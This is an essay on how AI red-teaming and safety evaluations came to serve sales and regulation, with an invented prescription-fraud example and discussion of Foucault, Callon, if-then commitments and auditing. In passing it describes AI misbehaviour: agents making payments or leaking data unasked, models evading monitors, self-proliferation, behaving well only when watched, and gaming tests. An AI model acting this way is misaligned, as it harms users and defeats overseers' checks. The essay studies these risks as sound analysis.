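# How safety testing and red-teaming inside AI companies came to serve commercial and regulatory ends

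## What testing inside AI companies consists of, and the question about its purpose

Companies that build large AI models test them during training, before release, and after the public has begun to use them. These *evaluations* are structured tests of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Many resemble an exam, with a fixed set of prompts (the inputs that a model answers), a rule for marking the answers, and a score at the end. Others simulate a job. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI built mock workplaces with email, a browser and sales software, gave the model ambiguous instructions, and counted how often it did damage that nobody had asked for, such as making a payment or leaking data. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this happened 3.4% of the time, compared with 18.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. With the written policy on asking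 for confirmation that users get by default, the rates were 3.0% and 8.0%, a smaller improvement.

*Red-teaming* is testing in which people or programs act as adversaries and try to make a system fail. The term passed from military exercises to computer security and then to AI. Success is harder to define for a chatbot than in computer security, where the target is usually a network and success means getting in. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes how a tester may take on the persona of a harasser or a terrorist, work out how such a person would misuse the model, and then judge whether its answers would do harm. A prompt that gets a model past its safety training is a *jailbreak*.

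The term "red-teaming" is used loosely. CSET (2025), a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, reported on a workshop where people from companies, government and universities acknowledged that red-teaming had no best practices yet. Some people also use the term for simply measuring a model's abilities, which causes problems because adversarial testing can prove that a flaw exists but not that a model has none.

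A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI runs one with 322 virology questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each question describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements, and the model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's warning mark is 31%, about what an expert at the 80th percentile scores, and Astra scored 55.78%. Other tests are open-ended. In one, OpenAI's staff gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find a way to break in. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a build that lacked some of the finished product's protections, and after another 12 hours it had one for the official release.

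Scoring these tests takes judgement because developers train models to refuse dangerous questions, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model knows the answer. Astra scored 63.33% on 60 questions about hands-on laboratory know-how, below OpenAI's warning mark of 80%. Counting every refusal as correct raises the score for the same answers to 90%. OpenAI published both figures and cautiously treated the higher one as decisive.

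### Who tests, when, and what comes out

Company staff do most of the testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house. Anthropic also uses crowd workers, hired through data-work platforms, for safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It has used crowd workers for some years. Gillespie and colleagues describe how Anthropic's researchers instructed several hundred untrained crowd workers to "make the AI behave badly". They also describe testing by invited experts, more than 50 of them for OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, and by volunteers, over 2,000 of whom attacked chatbots at the hacker conference DEF CON that year.

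Outside organisations do some of the testing. For Astra, OpenAI used SecureBio for biology, the security company Irregular for cyberattack, and Gray Swan for *prompt injection*, which means hiding hostile instructions in a web page or file that the model will read. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measured abilities that could help the model evade monitoring, such as control over what it writes in its visible reasoning, but did not directly test whether the model gets past monitors. Four private red-teaming organisations looked for jailbreaks. OpenAI also has an automated red-teamer, GPT-Red, that writes attacks on other models. One measured portion of the automated jailbreak testing used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, excluding the computing power of the attackers themselves.

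Testing starts well before the product is finished. Anthropic saves "snapshots" of a model at various points in training and evaluates several of them, along with a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards, so that refusals don't mask its abilities. OpenAI introduced alignment tests (tests of whether the model stays within what its users and developers intend) that Astra had to pass before the company's own staff could use it widely as a coding agent. After launch, OpenAI uses conversations that its models handled badly to build one of its main test sets for later models. It retires test sets when new models score close to full marks on them.

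The main public document is the *system card*, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which cover all of its models and come out on a separate schedule, and keeps a compliance framework that sets out how it meets California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI's leadership drew on an internal Safeguards Report, which contains details that attackers could use, when deciding to launch Astra. The system card includes a public summary of that report. The thresholds in all these documents come from each company's frontier safety framework, a written policy that ties test results to safeguards or to limits on development and release.

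### One figure in four places

In an invented example, a tester at an AI company writes 400 prompts asking for help forging medical prescriptions, which the company forbids the model to give. The model helps on 12 of the prompts, or 3%. Engineers adjust the model, the tester runs the same prompts again, and the model helps on 2, or 0.5%.

How much does 0.5% tell her? Suppose that the 400 prompts are a random draw from a large stock of similar ones. With a failure share p among n prompts, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) puts the upper limit at

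(p + z²/2n + z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For p = 0.005 and n = 400, the upper limit is about 1.8%. The lower limit, with a minus sign before the root, is about 0.1%. The same calculation for the first run gives a range from 1.7% to 5.2%. The fix almost certainly lowered the failure rate, but the true rate could be more than three times the 0.5% she writes down.

The calculation is also valid only if the prompts are a fair sample, which they are not, because one person made them up. And if the engineers used those 400 prompts to make the fix, the second run doesn't measure how well the fix works on other prompts. To guard against this, OpenAI drew half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker program whose output it had kept out of training.

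*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks an evaluation down into parts, including the source of the inputs, the criteria for a good answer, who judges the answers, the metric and the statistical analysis. The tester has all these details when the test is run. What happens to them when the resulting figure is passed on to other people?

The engineers treat the test result as a bug count, which has fallen from twelve to two. They have the transcripts, and each one shows a fault to repair. The count no longer comes with any statement of uncertainty, but nobody misses it, because a fault needs repair whether it appears once in a hundred prompts or once in a thousand. Nobody records who wrote the prompts, because everyone in the room already knows.

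A few weeks later the figure appears as a line in the system card: "Prescription fraud: 99.5% safe responses (previous version: 97.0%)". A careful developer also reports the uncertainty here. OpenAI prints 95% intervals for its fixed jailbreak tests and warns that error rates on its deliberately hard test sets are "not representative of average production traffic". But the card omits the prompts, partly because attackers could use them, and without them readers lack most of the information they need to tell what counted as a failure.

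*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who work with red-teaming data. It argues that testers construct harm through their choices of prompts, categories and metrics rather than discover it. Of the public data sets it compares, one defines harm by what human raters judged harmful and another by a fixed list of categories. Suppose three answers in the invented tester's second run had been borderline, opening with a warning and then helping a little. If she had counted them as failures, the run would have had 5 failures and the card would show 98.75%.

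Next, a sales team tells a hospital group that the model "blocks 99.5% of harmful requests". The test covered only one narrow kind of fraud, and the claim omits both the interval and the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 39% chance of getting through at least once. At the interval's upper limit of 1.8%, the chance is 84%. Some published tests do account for repeated attempts. Gray Swan estimated for OpenAI that, when the attacker had 15 attempts, prompt injections succeeded in 8.5% of cases against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

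Real launches show a milder version of the same loss of context. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a launch-day summary, describes Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than its predecessor. The full card explains that the attackers behind the fixed test were told to break earlier GPT models, so, as OpenAI notes there, poor scores for those models were to be expected. The claim still has some support, because Astra also did better against attackers quite unlike those in its training. The overview links to the card and also reports a result unhelpful to sales, that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor.

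Buyers and journalists then simplify the figures further. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities*, a trade-press article, compares the companies on 16 dimensions, including the page count of each system card. It lists a 4.7% attack success rate on coding for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 next to 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 before patching, although the same table lists different attack methods for the two.

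The invented case ends with an entry in the compliance file: "Adversarial testing for prohibited medical content: completed. Result: within internal limit of 1%." An auditor can check that the test took place, when it took place, and that the measured rate of 0.5% is below the limit. But the entry does not show that the data are compatible with a true rate of 1.8%, that one person wrote all the prompts, or that three answers were close calls. CSET describes a general form of this mistake, in which people treat an indicator of how a model might fail as a guarantee that it will not.

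No one has to lie at any step. The engineers' count, the line in the card and the compliance entry are all true, and the sales claim exaggerates in a familiar way. Some loss of detail is unavoidable, since a hospital's purchasing department is not going to read 400 transcripts.

### Did the uses come first?

All four uses occur in practice. Gillespie and colleagues observe that red-teaming reassures the public, governments and investors, and that the first company to "tame" its products could well capture the market. The question is whether companies have tested as they do from the start because testing sells products and satisfies regulators, or whether people with other concerns built the tests and these uses came later.

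Alvarado Garcia and colleagues write that red-teaming tends to cover risks that are easy to measure, that fit regulatory compliance, or that have caused public controversy. Testing today would look roughly like this if companies had designed it for those ends, but also if regulators and sales teams had adapted an existing practice to their needs. Telling which happened requires knowing the order of events: who ran the tests first, what problem they had, and what changed when others took an interest.

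There are three kinds of account of how this testing came to serve commercial and regulatory ends. A bottom-up account starts with the engineers, security staff and researchers who needed to find faults in particular systems, and only then explains how larger interests took up their methods. It explains each *uptake* separately, where an uptake occurs when an actor adopts an existing practice for its own purposes.

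Top-down accounts derive the tests from a general purpose or interest. In one version, safety planners designed testing to prevent catastrophe. In the other, testing serves the company's interest in revenue, reputation and light regulation.

According to the institutional account, company routines and law shape each other. Lawmakers write broad duties, companies work out how to comply in practice, and officials and courts come to accept the companies' version as the standard.

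These accounts part on five points, and on each of them evidence could favour one over the others:

- Origins: did the first testers have a fault to find, a catastrophe to prevent, or a product to protect?
- Change inside firms: when a company gives testing a department and a place in its marketing, do the tests themselves change, or only the audience for them?
- The writing of law: did legislators decide what developers should test for, or did they copy down what developers were already doing?
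- Effect on decisions: a bad result might delay a release or lead to new safeguards, or it might change nothing except the wording of the system card.
- Control of evaluators: who chooses the outsiders, pays them, and decides what they may see and publish?

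## The bottom-up account: practices first, uses later

The bottom-up account takes its method from a lecture that the French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault gave on 14 January 1976. In *Two Lectures* (1976), he argued that historians should study power through an "ascending" analysis, which starts with small mechanisms, such as the rules by which one hospital admits and watches its patients. Each mechanism has its own history and techniques. The historian then asks how larger forces, such as a state or a ruling class, took over, altered and spread those techniques. A "descending" analysis instead starts with the ruling class and deduces the small practices from what that class supposedly needed.

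Foucault studied punishment from the bottom up. He looked at what happened in places of imprisonment and torture rather than asking what gives a ruler the right to punish. He also advised against asking what powerful people have in mind, because he thought nobody could answer that. He paid more attention to instruments of knowledge (ways of observing, recording and investigating) than to ideology. A set of test prompts with a marking rule is one such instrument, so his method suits safety testing better than his examples might suggest.

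### The mad, the children and the argument against deduction

A top-down explanation of why Europeans locked up the mad is that the bourgeoisie, the class that owned property and businesses, had been dominant since the sixteenth or seventeenth century and had to get rid of mad people because they were useless to industrial production. Foucault objects that this deduction is too easy, since a historian can always make it.

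Foucault shows why with the policing of children's sexuality. The psychoanalyst Wilhelm Reich and others had explained it, up to a point, by the needs of production. They argued that the ruling class wanted bodies for work, so it suppressed any use of them that didn't contribute to it. Foucault replies that production in the early nineteenth century benefited from having more workers, so by the same reasoning the ruling class would have encouraged children to become sexually active early. Because the premise supports either practice equally well, it doesn't explain the one historians find.

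Suppose that repression and encouragement were each 50% likely, with or without bourgeois rule. Finding repression in the archives then wouldn't change the odds that class explains it. Foucault has shown that we can't use this evidence to tell whether class played a role, but he hasn't shown that it played none.

People did hold the view he was attacking. Harcourt's *Epilogue* describes militants of the period who saw institutions as mere tools and thought the real struggle was over power, a view close to what the philosopher Louis Althusser called the classic Marxist theory of the state.

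Those militants had a decent reply. Foucault works out the reversal only for children's sexuality; about the mad he just remarks that a bourgeois system could tolerate the opposite practice. One easy reason to supply is that asylums cost money and families could have kept mad relatives at home. More importantly, a class theorist can add detail. Perhaps employers gained from sexual restraint when workers were plentiful and from large families when workers were scarce. That version predicts different practices at different dates, which a historian can check. Foucault's argument therefore defeats a careless deduction, but not every explanation that starts from the top.

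Foucault's own explanation starts with the people who did the confining and the watching, above all parents, other relatives and doctors, who had needs of their own. Later, their techniques became profitable or politically useful, and the state took them over. He thinks the bourgeoisie never cared about the mad or about masturbation, but that the procedures of surveillance, medical classification and exclusion came to serve its interests. He names no doctor or asylum in support of this and gives hardly any dates. He had written a book on madness, but the lecture is a programme for research, and he says only that one "could easily" demonstrate the point.

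### How somebody else comes to want a practice

Foucault barely explains how a technique gets from a family doctor to a state. He says the techniques revealed their usefulness and, "as a natural consequence, all of a sudden", the state colonised them. But usefulness doesn't naturally lead to uptake. Plenty of useful practices stay where they are because nobody with money hears of them, or because a rival gets there first. The philosopher Gilles Deleuze, lecturing on Foucault's work ten years later, located the link between local techniques and the state in institutions, which he treated as forms that gather up small local relations of power (*Seminar on Foucault, 1985-1986*, 1986). Deleuze shows historians where to look for uptake, but not what people do there.

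The French sociologist Michel Callon watched people attempt it, in a case about scallops. Callon (1986), in *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, follows three marine researchers who had seen scallop farming in Japan. The farmers there hung collectors in the sea, the larvae attached themselves and grew in shelter, and the young scallops then spent two or three years on the sea bed before harvest. In France, overfishing, starfish and cold winters had ruined the stock at Brest, and the fishermen of nearby St Brieuc Bay feared that theirs would go the same way. The researchers wanted to try the Japanese method in the bay, and for that they needed other people. Callon calls the process *translation*, because they restated what others wanted in terms of their own project. He divides it into four steps, which can overlap:

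- *Problematisation* is defining a problem so that others can't get around the people who propose to solve it. The researchers argued that the fishermen's income, the scientists' knowledge and the scallops' survival all depended on one question: do the larvae of the French species attach themselves?
- *Interessement* covers the devices that hold others to the roles proposed for them and keep competitors away. For the larvae the device was a netted bag that starfish couldn't enter. For the fishermen's representatives it was a series of meetings, with graphs of the falling stock.
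- *Enrolment* is the bargaining through which others accept those roles. The researchers looked for calmer water and better materials for the collectors. Fewer larvae attached themselves than in Japan, but scientific colleagues accepted the number as sufficient, provided that the researchers credited earlier work. The fishermen's representatives agreed without any discussion.
- *Mobilisation* lets a few stand for many. About a hundred larvae, by now converted into tables and curves, stood for all the scallops in the bay, and a few delegates stood for all the fishermen.

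The arrangement then failed. In later years the collectors stayed empty. One Christmas Eve a crowd of fishermen went into the protected area and took the scallops that had grown there, despite what their delegates had agreed to. The researchers' director and funders began to have doubts. Callon calls this last stage *dissidence*. He describes both the fishermen and the scallops as dissidents because he has made it a rule to use one vocabulary for people and animals, but the four steps can be used without that rule.

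Callon's steps fill much of the gap in Foucault's explanation, in which the usefulness of a practice reveals itself. For Callon, somebody has to argue that the practice is useful, build something that makes the claim plausible, and bargain over the terms. The attempt can fail even after everyone has agreed to take part. Callon's researchers went looking for allies, but a regulator or a sales manager may come looking for a test that suits a purpose they already have. The same steps then apply with the regulator or manager doing the recruiting, so a historian has to establish each time who approached whom.

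### What a test result stands for

Mobilisation matters especially for tests, because in every test a few things stand for many. Trevor Pinch, an early sociologist of testing, wrote in 1993 that "we live in the age of the test", a claim that Stark (2020), in *Testing and Being Tested in Pandemic Times*, thought even truer in the year of COVID-19. The sociologists' central point is that a test result from one setting bears on another only if the two are alike in the ways that matter. People can't establish this from the test itself, so they have to judge it, and enough of them have to agree.

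Donald MacKenzie's study of missile accuracy (1989) is the classic case. American crews fired intercontinental missiles from California towards the Marshall Islands, and analysts used these flights to estimate the missiles' accuracy. In a war the missiles would have flown from the American interior over the Arctic. Nobody could test that route, so the claim to accuracy depended on experts agreeing that the two flights were similar enough. Marres and Stark (2020), in *Put to the Test*, quote MacKenzie's conclusion that neither logic nor reality is enough to explain why people routinely accept test results as fact. The explanation also requires the practices that accredited experts share.

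*An Assessment of the Intercept Test Program* (Gronlund, Wright and Young, 2001) examined the "limits and artificialities" of the first five intercept tests of an American missile-defence system and discussed what more realistic testing would require. Experts can accept every recorded hit in such tests and still disagree about whether the hits are good evidence of performance in a real attack.

A red-teaming score contains the same judgement. Take again the invented tester whose model helped with 2 of her 400 requests for forged prescriptions. Suppose that 360 of the prompts ask for the forgery outright and 40 disguise it as a pharmacy training exercise, and that the model's true failure rate is 0.2% on the plain requests and 3% on the disguised ones. If w is the share of disguised requests, the overall failure rate in per cent is

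0.2(1 − w) + 3w.

In her test, w is 0.1 and the rate comes to 0.48%, which fits the 0.5% she recorded. If people who really want forged prescriptions use the disguise 70% of the time, the rate for the same model is 2.16%, more than four times as high. Running 40,000 prompts in her original mix would shrink the statistical uncertainty around 0.48%, but it wouldn't help her estimate w for those people.

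The engineers who fix the model don't need w, because a fault needs fixing however many people will run into it. A hospital that wants to know how often the product will fail does need it, as does an official deciding whether a 0.5% failure rate is acceptable. When other people use the engineers' failure rate, they have to add a judgement of similarity that the engineers never had to make, and they often do so without noticing.

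People can also describe what they study differently depending on whom they need to convince. *Testing planets* (2020) draws on fieldwork with a NASA team that had uncertain funding and no settled mission. The scientists described the moon they hoped to explore differently as they appealed to institutions at different stages of support, calling it "uncooperative" at one point and "multiple" at another. An AI tester might likewise describe the same 400 prompts as a bug hunt to a colleague and as a measure of misuse risk to an official.

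Marres and Stark think MacKenzie's explanation is dated, because he set out to explain why people accept test results and now they often don't. Marres and Stark would rather study what a test leads to, and their example is the atmospheric testing of nuclear weapons. A physicist at Kodak traced fogged film to fallout from the first atomic explosion, which took place some 1,300 miles from the farm that had supplied corn husks for the packaging paper. A consumer magazine tested milk. From 1958 a citizens' committee in St Louis asked families for children's baby teeth, received almost 15,000 in the first year, and found four times as much radioactive strontium in the teeth of children born in 1954 as in those born in 1951. The survey helped bring about the test-ban treaty of 1963.

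The committee had almost no power, and it used the testers' own methods against them. Foucault's lecture is mostly about states and classes taking over the techniques of less powerful people. The reverse can also happen, as when a journalist or campaigner runs the same kind of jailbreak test that a company uses and publishes the failures.

### Red-teaming seen from below

None of these works deals with AI red-teaming. The following paragraphs apply them to it, but this is an interpretation, not a published finding. Only dated records can show whether things happened this way.

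A bottom-up account begins with the people who do the testing. They include engineers with a faulty product, security staff who are used to attacking their own systems, and crowd workers told to provoke a chatbot. "The AI industry" is as vague an agent as "the bourgeoisie" was. The testers' techniques include adopting a persona, logging the prompts that got through, deciding what counts as a failure, and running the same prompts again after a fix. A historian would want to trace each technique separately, since they may have different origins. The name "red-teaming" comes from the military, but a marking scheme for chatbot answers has no obvious military origin.

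It also helps to separate the practice into its parts, because hardly anyone adopts all of it, as we saw with the four uses of the tester's figure. Foucault's remark about the mad applies fairly directly here. A hospital's purchasing department can use a procedure that turns a chatbot's answers to a fake pharmacist into figures for comparing suppliers, though it has no interest in the answers themselves.

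Each uptake then needs its own explanation, which can follow the order of Callon's steps. In a hypothetical case, an official has to oversee AI models with a small staff and no access to the models. A company's policy team tells her that what matters is whether developers have attacked their own systems before release. If she accepts this, the people who know how to run such attacks become indispensable to her (problematisation). The company shows her a system card and invites her to watch a red-teaming event, and she pays less attention to other ideas, such as licences or stricter liability (interessement). They agree that the company will test and report and that she will read the reports, and both sides compromise on how much to disclose (enrolment). Eventually, 400 prompts about prescriptions and a few thousand others stand for everything people might do with the model (mobilisation).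 A week after launch, somebody posts a jailbreak that resembles none of them, and the official has to decide whether those prompts ever represented real misuse.

The official might equally have gone to the company first and asked what it could show her. The rule could have been identical, but the company would have had less say in defining the problem.

Once people put a test to a new use, researchers can look for changes in the test itself. Buyers who compare suppliers need stable prompts, which gives testers who serve them a reason to freeze a prompt set that bug-hunters would have kept changing. Auditors need signatures and dates. The lean towards compliance that Alvarado Garcia and colleagues describe should likewise appear only after officials and auditors start using the results.

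Foucault's reversal provides a check on the rival explanations. The profit motive, the simplest of them, doesn't by itself explain why AI companies red-team, because it also gives them reasons not to. Red-teaming costs money, can delay a launch, and leaves written proof that the company knew about a fault, which a plaintiff could use in court. Fear of catastrophe isn't enough by itself either, since a company that was sufficiently afraid might test obsessively or might not build the model at all. Both explanations need additional facts about the particular time, such as that large customers had begun to ask for test results. Those facts can be dated, and they may turn out to be later than the tests they are meant to explain.

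### Design, usefulness and blame

The method can lead a historian to overlook planning. Some tests are designed for a particular use from the start, as the US Air Force's test programme for the MX nuclear missile was in the 1980s. The Congressional Budget Office, which analyses spending for the US Congress, reported that the programme would use up about three-quarters of all the MX missiles purchased. The stated purpose of the first phase of operational testing was to produce a confident estimate of accuracy and reliability, which planners needed for choosing targets. Dangerous-capability evaluations may be more like the MX tests than like bug-hunting. A virology exam with a warning threshold set at the level of a strong expert seems unlikely to have begun as a way to find faults in a chatbot.

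Foucault's advice not to ask what powerful people intend makes the problem worse, because a historian who follows it won't look for a memo laying out the plan. It is bad advice for studying companies that write policies and strategy papers. A defender could correctly reply that planners are local people too, with their own techniques and worries, but if every planner counts as local, no evidence could contradict the bottom-up account. A fair rule would be that a test came from above if the people who ordered it could impose it and had recorded the later use as its purpose before anyone ran it.

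People who study testing tend to make the opposite mistake and treat practices as consciously designed tests. *State work and the testing concours of citizenship*, an article on how states test migrants, warns of this habit, which may come from studying laboratories. Someone who pesters a chatbot for fun and posts the result has tested it without designing a test. A search of company archives for documents with "evaluation" in the title would miss such people and make the history look more planned than it was.

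The word "useful" also suggests *functionalism*, which explains a practice by what it does for the larger system. Foucault rejects this kind of explanation. In the first of the two lectures, he complained that functionalist thinking hides the conflicts that produced institutions. Yet a week later, in the second, he said that the techniques for excluding the mad "consolidated the system and contributed to its overall functioning", which is itself a functionalist claim. Explaining red-teaming's survival by its usefulness to companies is circular if the only evidence of that usefulness is that red-teaming survives.

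To answer the objection, the account must separate why a practice began from why it survived, and identify the people who acted on its benefits. A benefit can't cause the practice that produces it, but it can cause the practice to continue if somebody notices the benefit and acts on it. For example, a sales director sees that a red-teaming score helped win a contract and asks for the same test next year, with a budget. Each step leaves traces, such as emails, invoices and job advertisements. The account also needs cases in which usefulness made no difference, such as tests that buyers would have liked but nobody kept up, or tests that went on for years and helped only the engineers. It can't answer the objection without a measure of usefulness that doesn't depend on whether a practice survived.

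The method is harder to defend on responsibility. Foucault says that power is never in anybody's hands, and Callon declines on principle to call the beliefs of the researchers he studied mistaken. Suppose the hospital in the invented example relies on the claim "blocks 99.5% of harmful requests" and a patient is harmed. A historian using this method could describe every step that led to the claim without being able to tell the patient whom to blame.

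Callon's idea of the spokesman helps somewhat. Each time a result is taken up, somebody claims that a few cases represent many, and one can ask what grounds that person had. In the example, the sales manager extended a result about prescription fraud to harmful requests in general. Foucault's and Callon's methods can identify who made the decisive claims, but whether the sales manager had a duty to check, or the hospital had a duty to ask, is a matter of law and ethics.

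### What would count against it

If the practices came first, dated records should show people running a recognisable form of a test before any buyer, executive or official had a use for it. The earliest documents should be about particular faults. Different users should have taken up different parts of the practice at different times, usually after somebody argued for it, and some attempts to recruit users should have failed. Some features that made sense for the first job should also survive in later ones where they serve no purpose, such as a scoring scale that suited one team's debugging and now appears in documents for people who don't debug.

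A memo in which a company's leaders asked for its first tests in order to win customers or head off regulation would refute the bottom-up account for that company. A law that required a kind of test no developer had yet run would refute it for that kind of test. If several companies started the same test within months of a new legal duty, and none had run a small-scale version earlier, the uses almost certainly came first. Jailbreak testing and dangerous-capability evaluations may have quite different histories, so the account could be right about only one of them.

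## Top-down accounts: testing as a safety plan and as a corporate instrument

Dangerous-capability evaluations are the most likely exception to the bottom-up account, because people wrote down their purpose when hardly any of them existed. In May 2023, twenty-one researchers, thirteen of them at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, published a plan for testing AI models for severe risks. Their paper is the most complete statement of the view that testing is a safety tool. The rival view, that testing mainly serves the companies, comes mostly from outside academics and campaigners.

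### A plan against catastrophe

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that developers don't choose everything a model learns. A company that trains a model to write code may find that it can also break into networks. Some of these unplanned abilities could cause harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, if a person misused them or the model used them in ways nobody asked for. Rules about risky uses, such as the list of "high-risk" applications in the draft EU AI Act, would miss part of this danger, because a model that can help build a weapon still has that ability when a shop uses it to answer customers. Somebody therefore has to examine the model itself.

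The plan calls for dangerous-capability evaluations and for alignment evaluations, which here measure whether a model tends to do harm. Shevlane and colleagues list nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattack, manipulation, help with weapons, and "self-proliferation", in which a model escapes, earns money and rents computers to run copies of itself. Their rule of thumb is that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that its training has given it the wrong goals.

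Before a large training run, staff would test smaller or earlier models and try to forecast how the new one would score, then test the new model at regular intervals during training. If the results were bad enough, the company would delay or pause the run, find out where the worrying ability came from, and change the training method or settle for a weaker model. Before release, the company's own testers, outside researchers and independent auditors would all examine the model, and a small group of users would get it first. Testing would continue after release, because people use models in ways that nobody foresaw. Eventually a regulator or an auditor might have to approve a risky training run before it could start.

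In a footnote, Shevlane and colleagues advise developers not to promise customers or investors firm launch dates, since a test result might force a delay. A sales department probably wouldn't ask for this restriction.

Shevlane and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation could fail or do harm. A model may have abilities that its developers haven't noticed. GPT-3 had been around for many months before researchers showed how much better models do when prompted to reason step by step. A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well only then. Companies might train models to pass the tests, much as Volkswagen designed cars to pass emissions tests. Publishing results might show a competitor that it is falling behind and tempt it to cut corners on safety. They call evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and they worry that people will trust it too much.

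Developers already measured bias, toxicity, truthfulness and the copying of copyrighted text when Shevlane and colleagues proposed "extending this toolbox" to extreme risks in 2023. A team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center had also tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. The 2023 paper therefore can't explain the older tests or the extreme-risk tests that came before it. But it does show that people at the leading companies wanted the new tests for a stated purpose that few earlier evaluations had served.

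### The if-then rule

Shevlane and colleagues don't specify which test result should trigger which response. Frontier safety frameworks do, with a conditional rule. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and if they aren't ready, the developer delays deployment or further development until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who had run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explained the rule in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment primer. The newsletter Transformer credits the idea to several people and organizations, including Karnofsky, the researcher Paul Christiano, the UK government and METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models work on their own.

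Suppose X is the ability to guide an untrained person through growing a dangerous virus. Y might be filters that block such help, plus enough security to stop thieves from copying the model. Nobody can safely test X directly, so the company needs a substitute, such as the virology questions for which OpenAI's warning mark is 31%. Somebody then has to judge how close a model with a given score is to having X.

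The warning also has to come early enough. Suppose the company runs the test every t months and needs s months to build the safeguards. In the worst case, its models pass the warning mark the day after a test. The company finds out t months later and has the safeguards ready s months after that. The warning mark must therefore be at least

t + s

months of progress below the danger. With tests every three months and safeguards that take six months to build, the margin is nine months. If progress speeds up and the models cover that distance in four months, the safeguards will be five months late. The company then has to stop and wait, which is the costliest thing the rule can require.

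Karnofsky presented the rule as a way to prepare for risks "without unnecessarily slowing the development of new technology". He thought that even the most powerful models of 2024 were not yet capable enough to pose the catastrophic risks he had in mind. A company could therefore adopt the rule without stopping anything it was doing at the time. His plan settled the form of the rule but left many details open. Later that year, he described six candidates for X in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024). In another article, *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024), he favoured releasing risk practices early and improving them over time, as companies do with AI products.

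Those details can determine whether an if-then rule stops development. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, imagines a rule written in 2020 that would pause development if models behaved deceptively or pretended to share their developers' aims. The post argues that models have since done such things or come close, so companies should pause now. A developer could accept if-then rules and still continue, replying that people in 2020 were guessing and that today's thresholds reflect a better understanding of the danger.

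### What auditors need from the law

A *theory of change* is an organisation's explanation of how its work will achieve its goal. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* gives one for an outside evaluator that initially focused on deceptive models. Without good tests, a company may only learn that it has released a misaligned model when an accident happens, so it has to get the model right first time. If testers catch such models during training or before release, the company can learn from each failure and try again. Vivid test results might also persuade officials and the public to support stricter rules.

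Apollo wants auditors to examine the design of training runs, the plans for deployment, security, and the institutions in charge, including regulators, as well as the finished model. Although it mainly fears a catastrophe, it also counts commercial benefits in favour of auditing. Effective audits would make AI a less risky investment and could raise public trust, leading to wider use. If auditing became profitable, the profits could pay for safety research.

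The theory depends on two assumptions about regulation. The first is that it will require independent outside audits. Apollo saw goodwill towards audits inside the leading companies but expected friction as models became both riskier and more profitable. It argued that if companies choose their own auditors, the auditors will compete on price and safety will suffer. Apollo compared this to financial auditing before the 2008 crisis and wanted regulators to choose the auditors.

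The second assumption is that regulation will require companies to act on worrying results. Otherwise, Apollo says, "there is not much point in doing audits". Apollo also assumes, among other things, that only a handful of organisations can build the most powerful models, that developers don't train models to pass the audits, and that no sudden jump in ability produces models that fool every test at once.

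Apollo also warns that a company could use audits as "fig leaves" or, after an accident, as a legal shield.

### An objection from people who share the fear

*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, another LessWrong post, attacks these assumptions. Its author advises ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI, and wants a ban on superintelligence. The author thinks evaluation began as a safety project and ended up helping the companies.

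The first argument is that Apollo's plan relies on rules that don't exist. The author writes of Apollo's two legal assumptions, "There is no such regulation". The author knows of no company that has had to block, postpone or restrict a model because of an outside evaluation, and so argues that the money and talent spent on evaluation would do more good in a campaign for binding rules.

The author also thinks evaluators have reversed the burden of proof. If experts disagree about whether a research programme could kill everyone, its developers should have to prove that it won't. Evaluators instead let development continue until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous, which leaves the proof to charities and government bodies. Even the UK AI Security Institute says its tests aren't meant to designate any system as "safe".

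The remaining argument is that the evaluators aren't independent. Companies decide whether and when evaluators get access to a model, and what they must keep confidential. The post quotes METR's chief executive as saying that she wouldn't describe any of METR's work up to then as meaningful oversight. It also cites unnamed insiders who said they couldn't criticise a company publicly without losing access. Open Philanthropy, which gave Apollo its initial funding, had also funded OpenAI. People also move between evaluators, funders and companies. Karnofsky, for example, later went to work for Anthropic.

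Several readers disagreed in the comments. One listed existing laws, including the EU AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and South Korea's AI law, and believed that evaluators had often helped to get such laws passed. Another pointed out that the EU's code of practice requires outside evaluations for the most serious risks. Others argued that working tests make laws easier to pass, because a legislature then only has to make cooperation with evaluators compulsory. They said that a law without a workable test is hard to draft and even harder to enforce.

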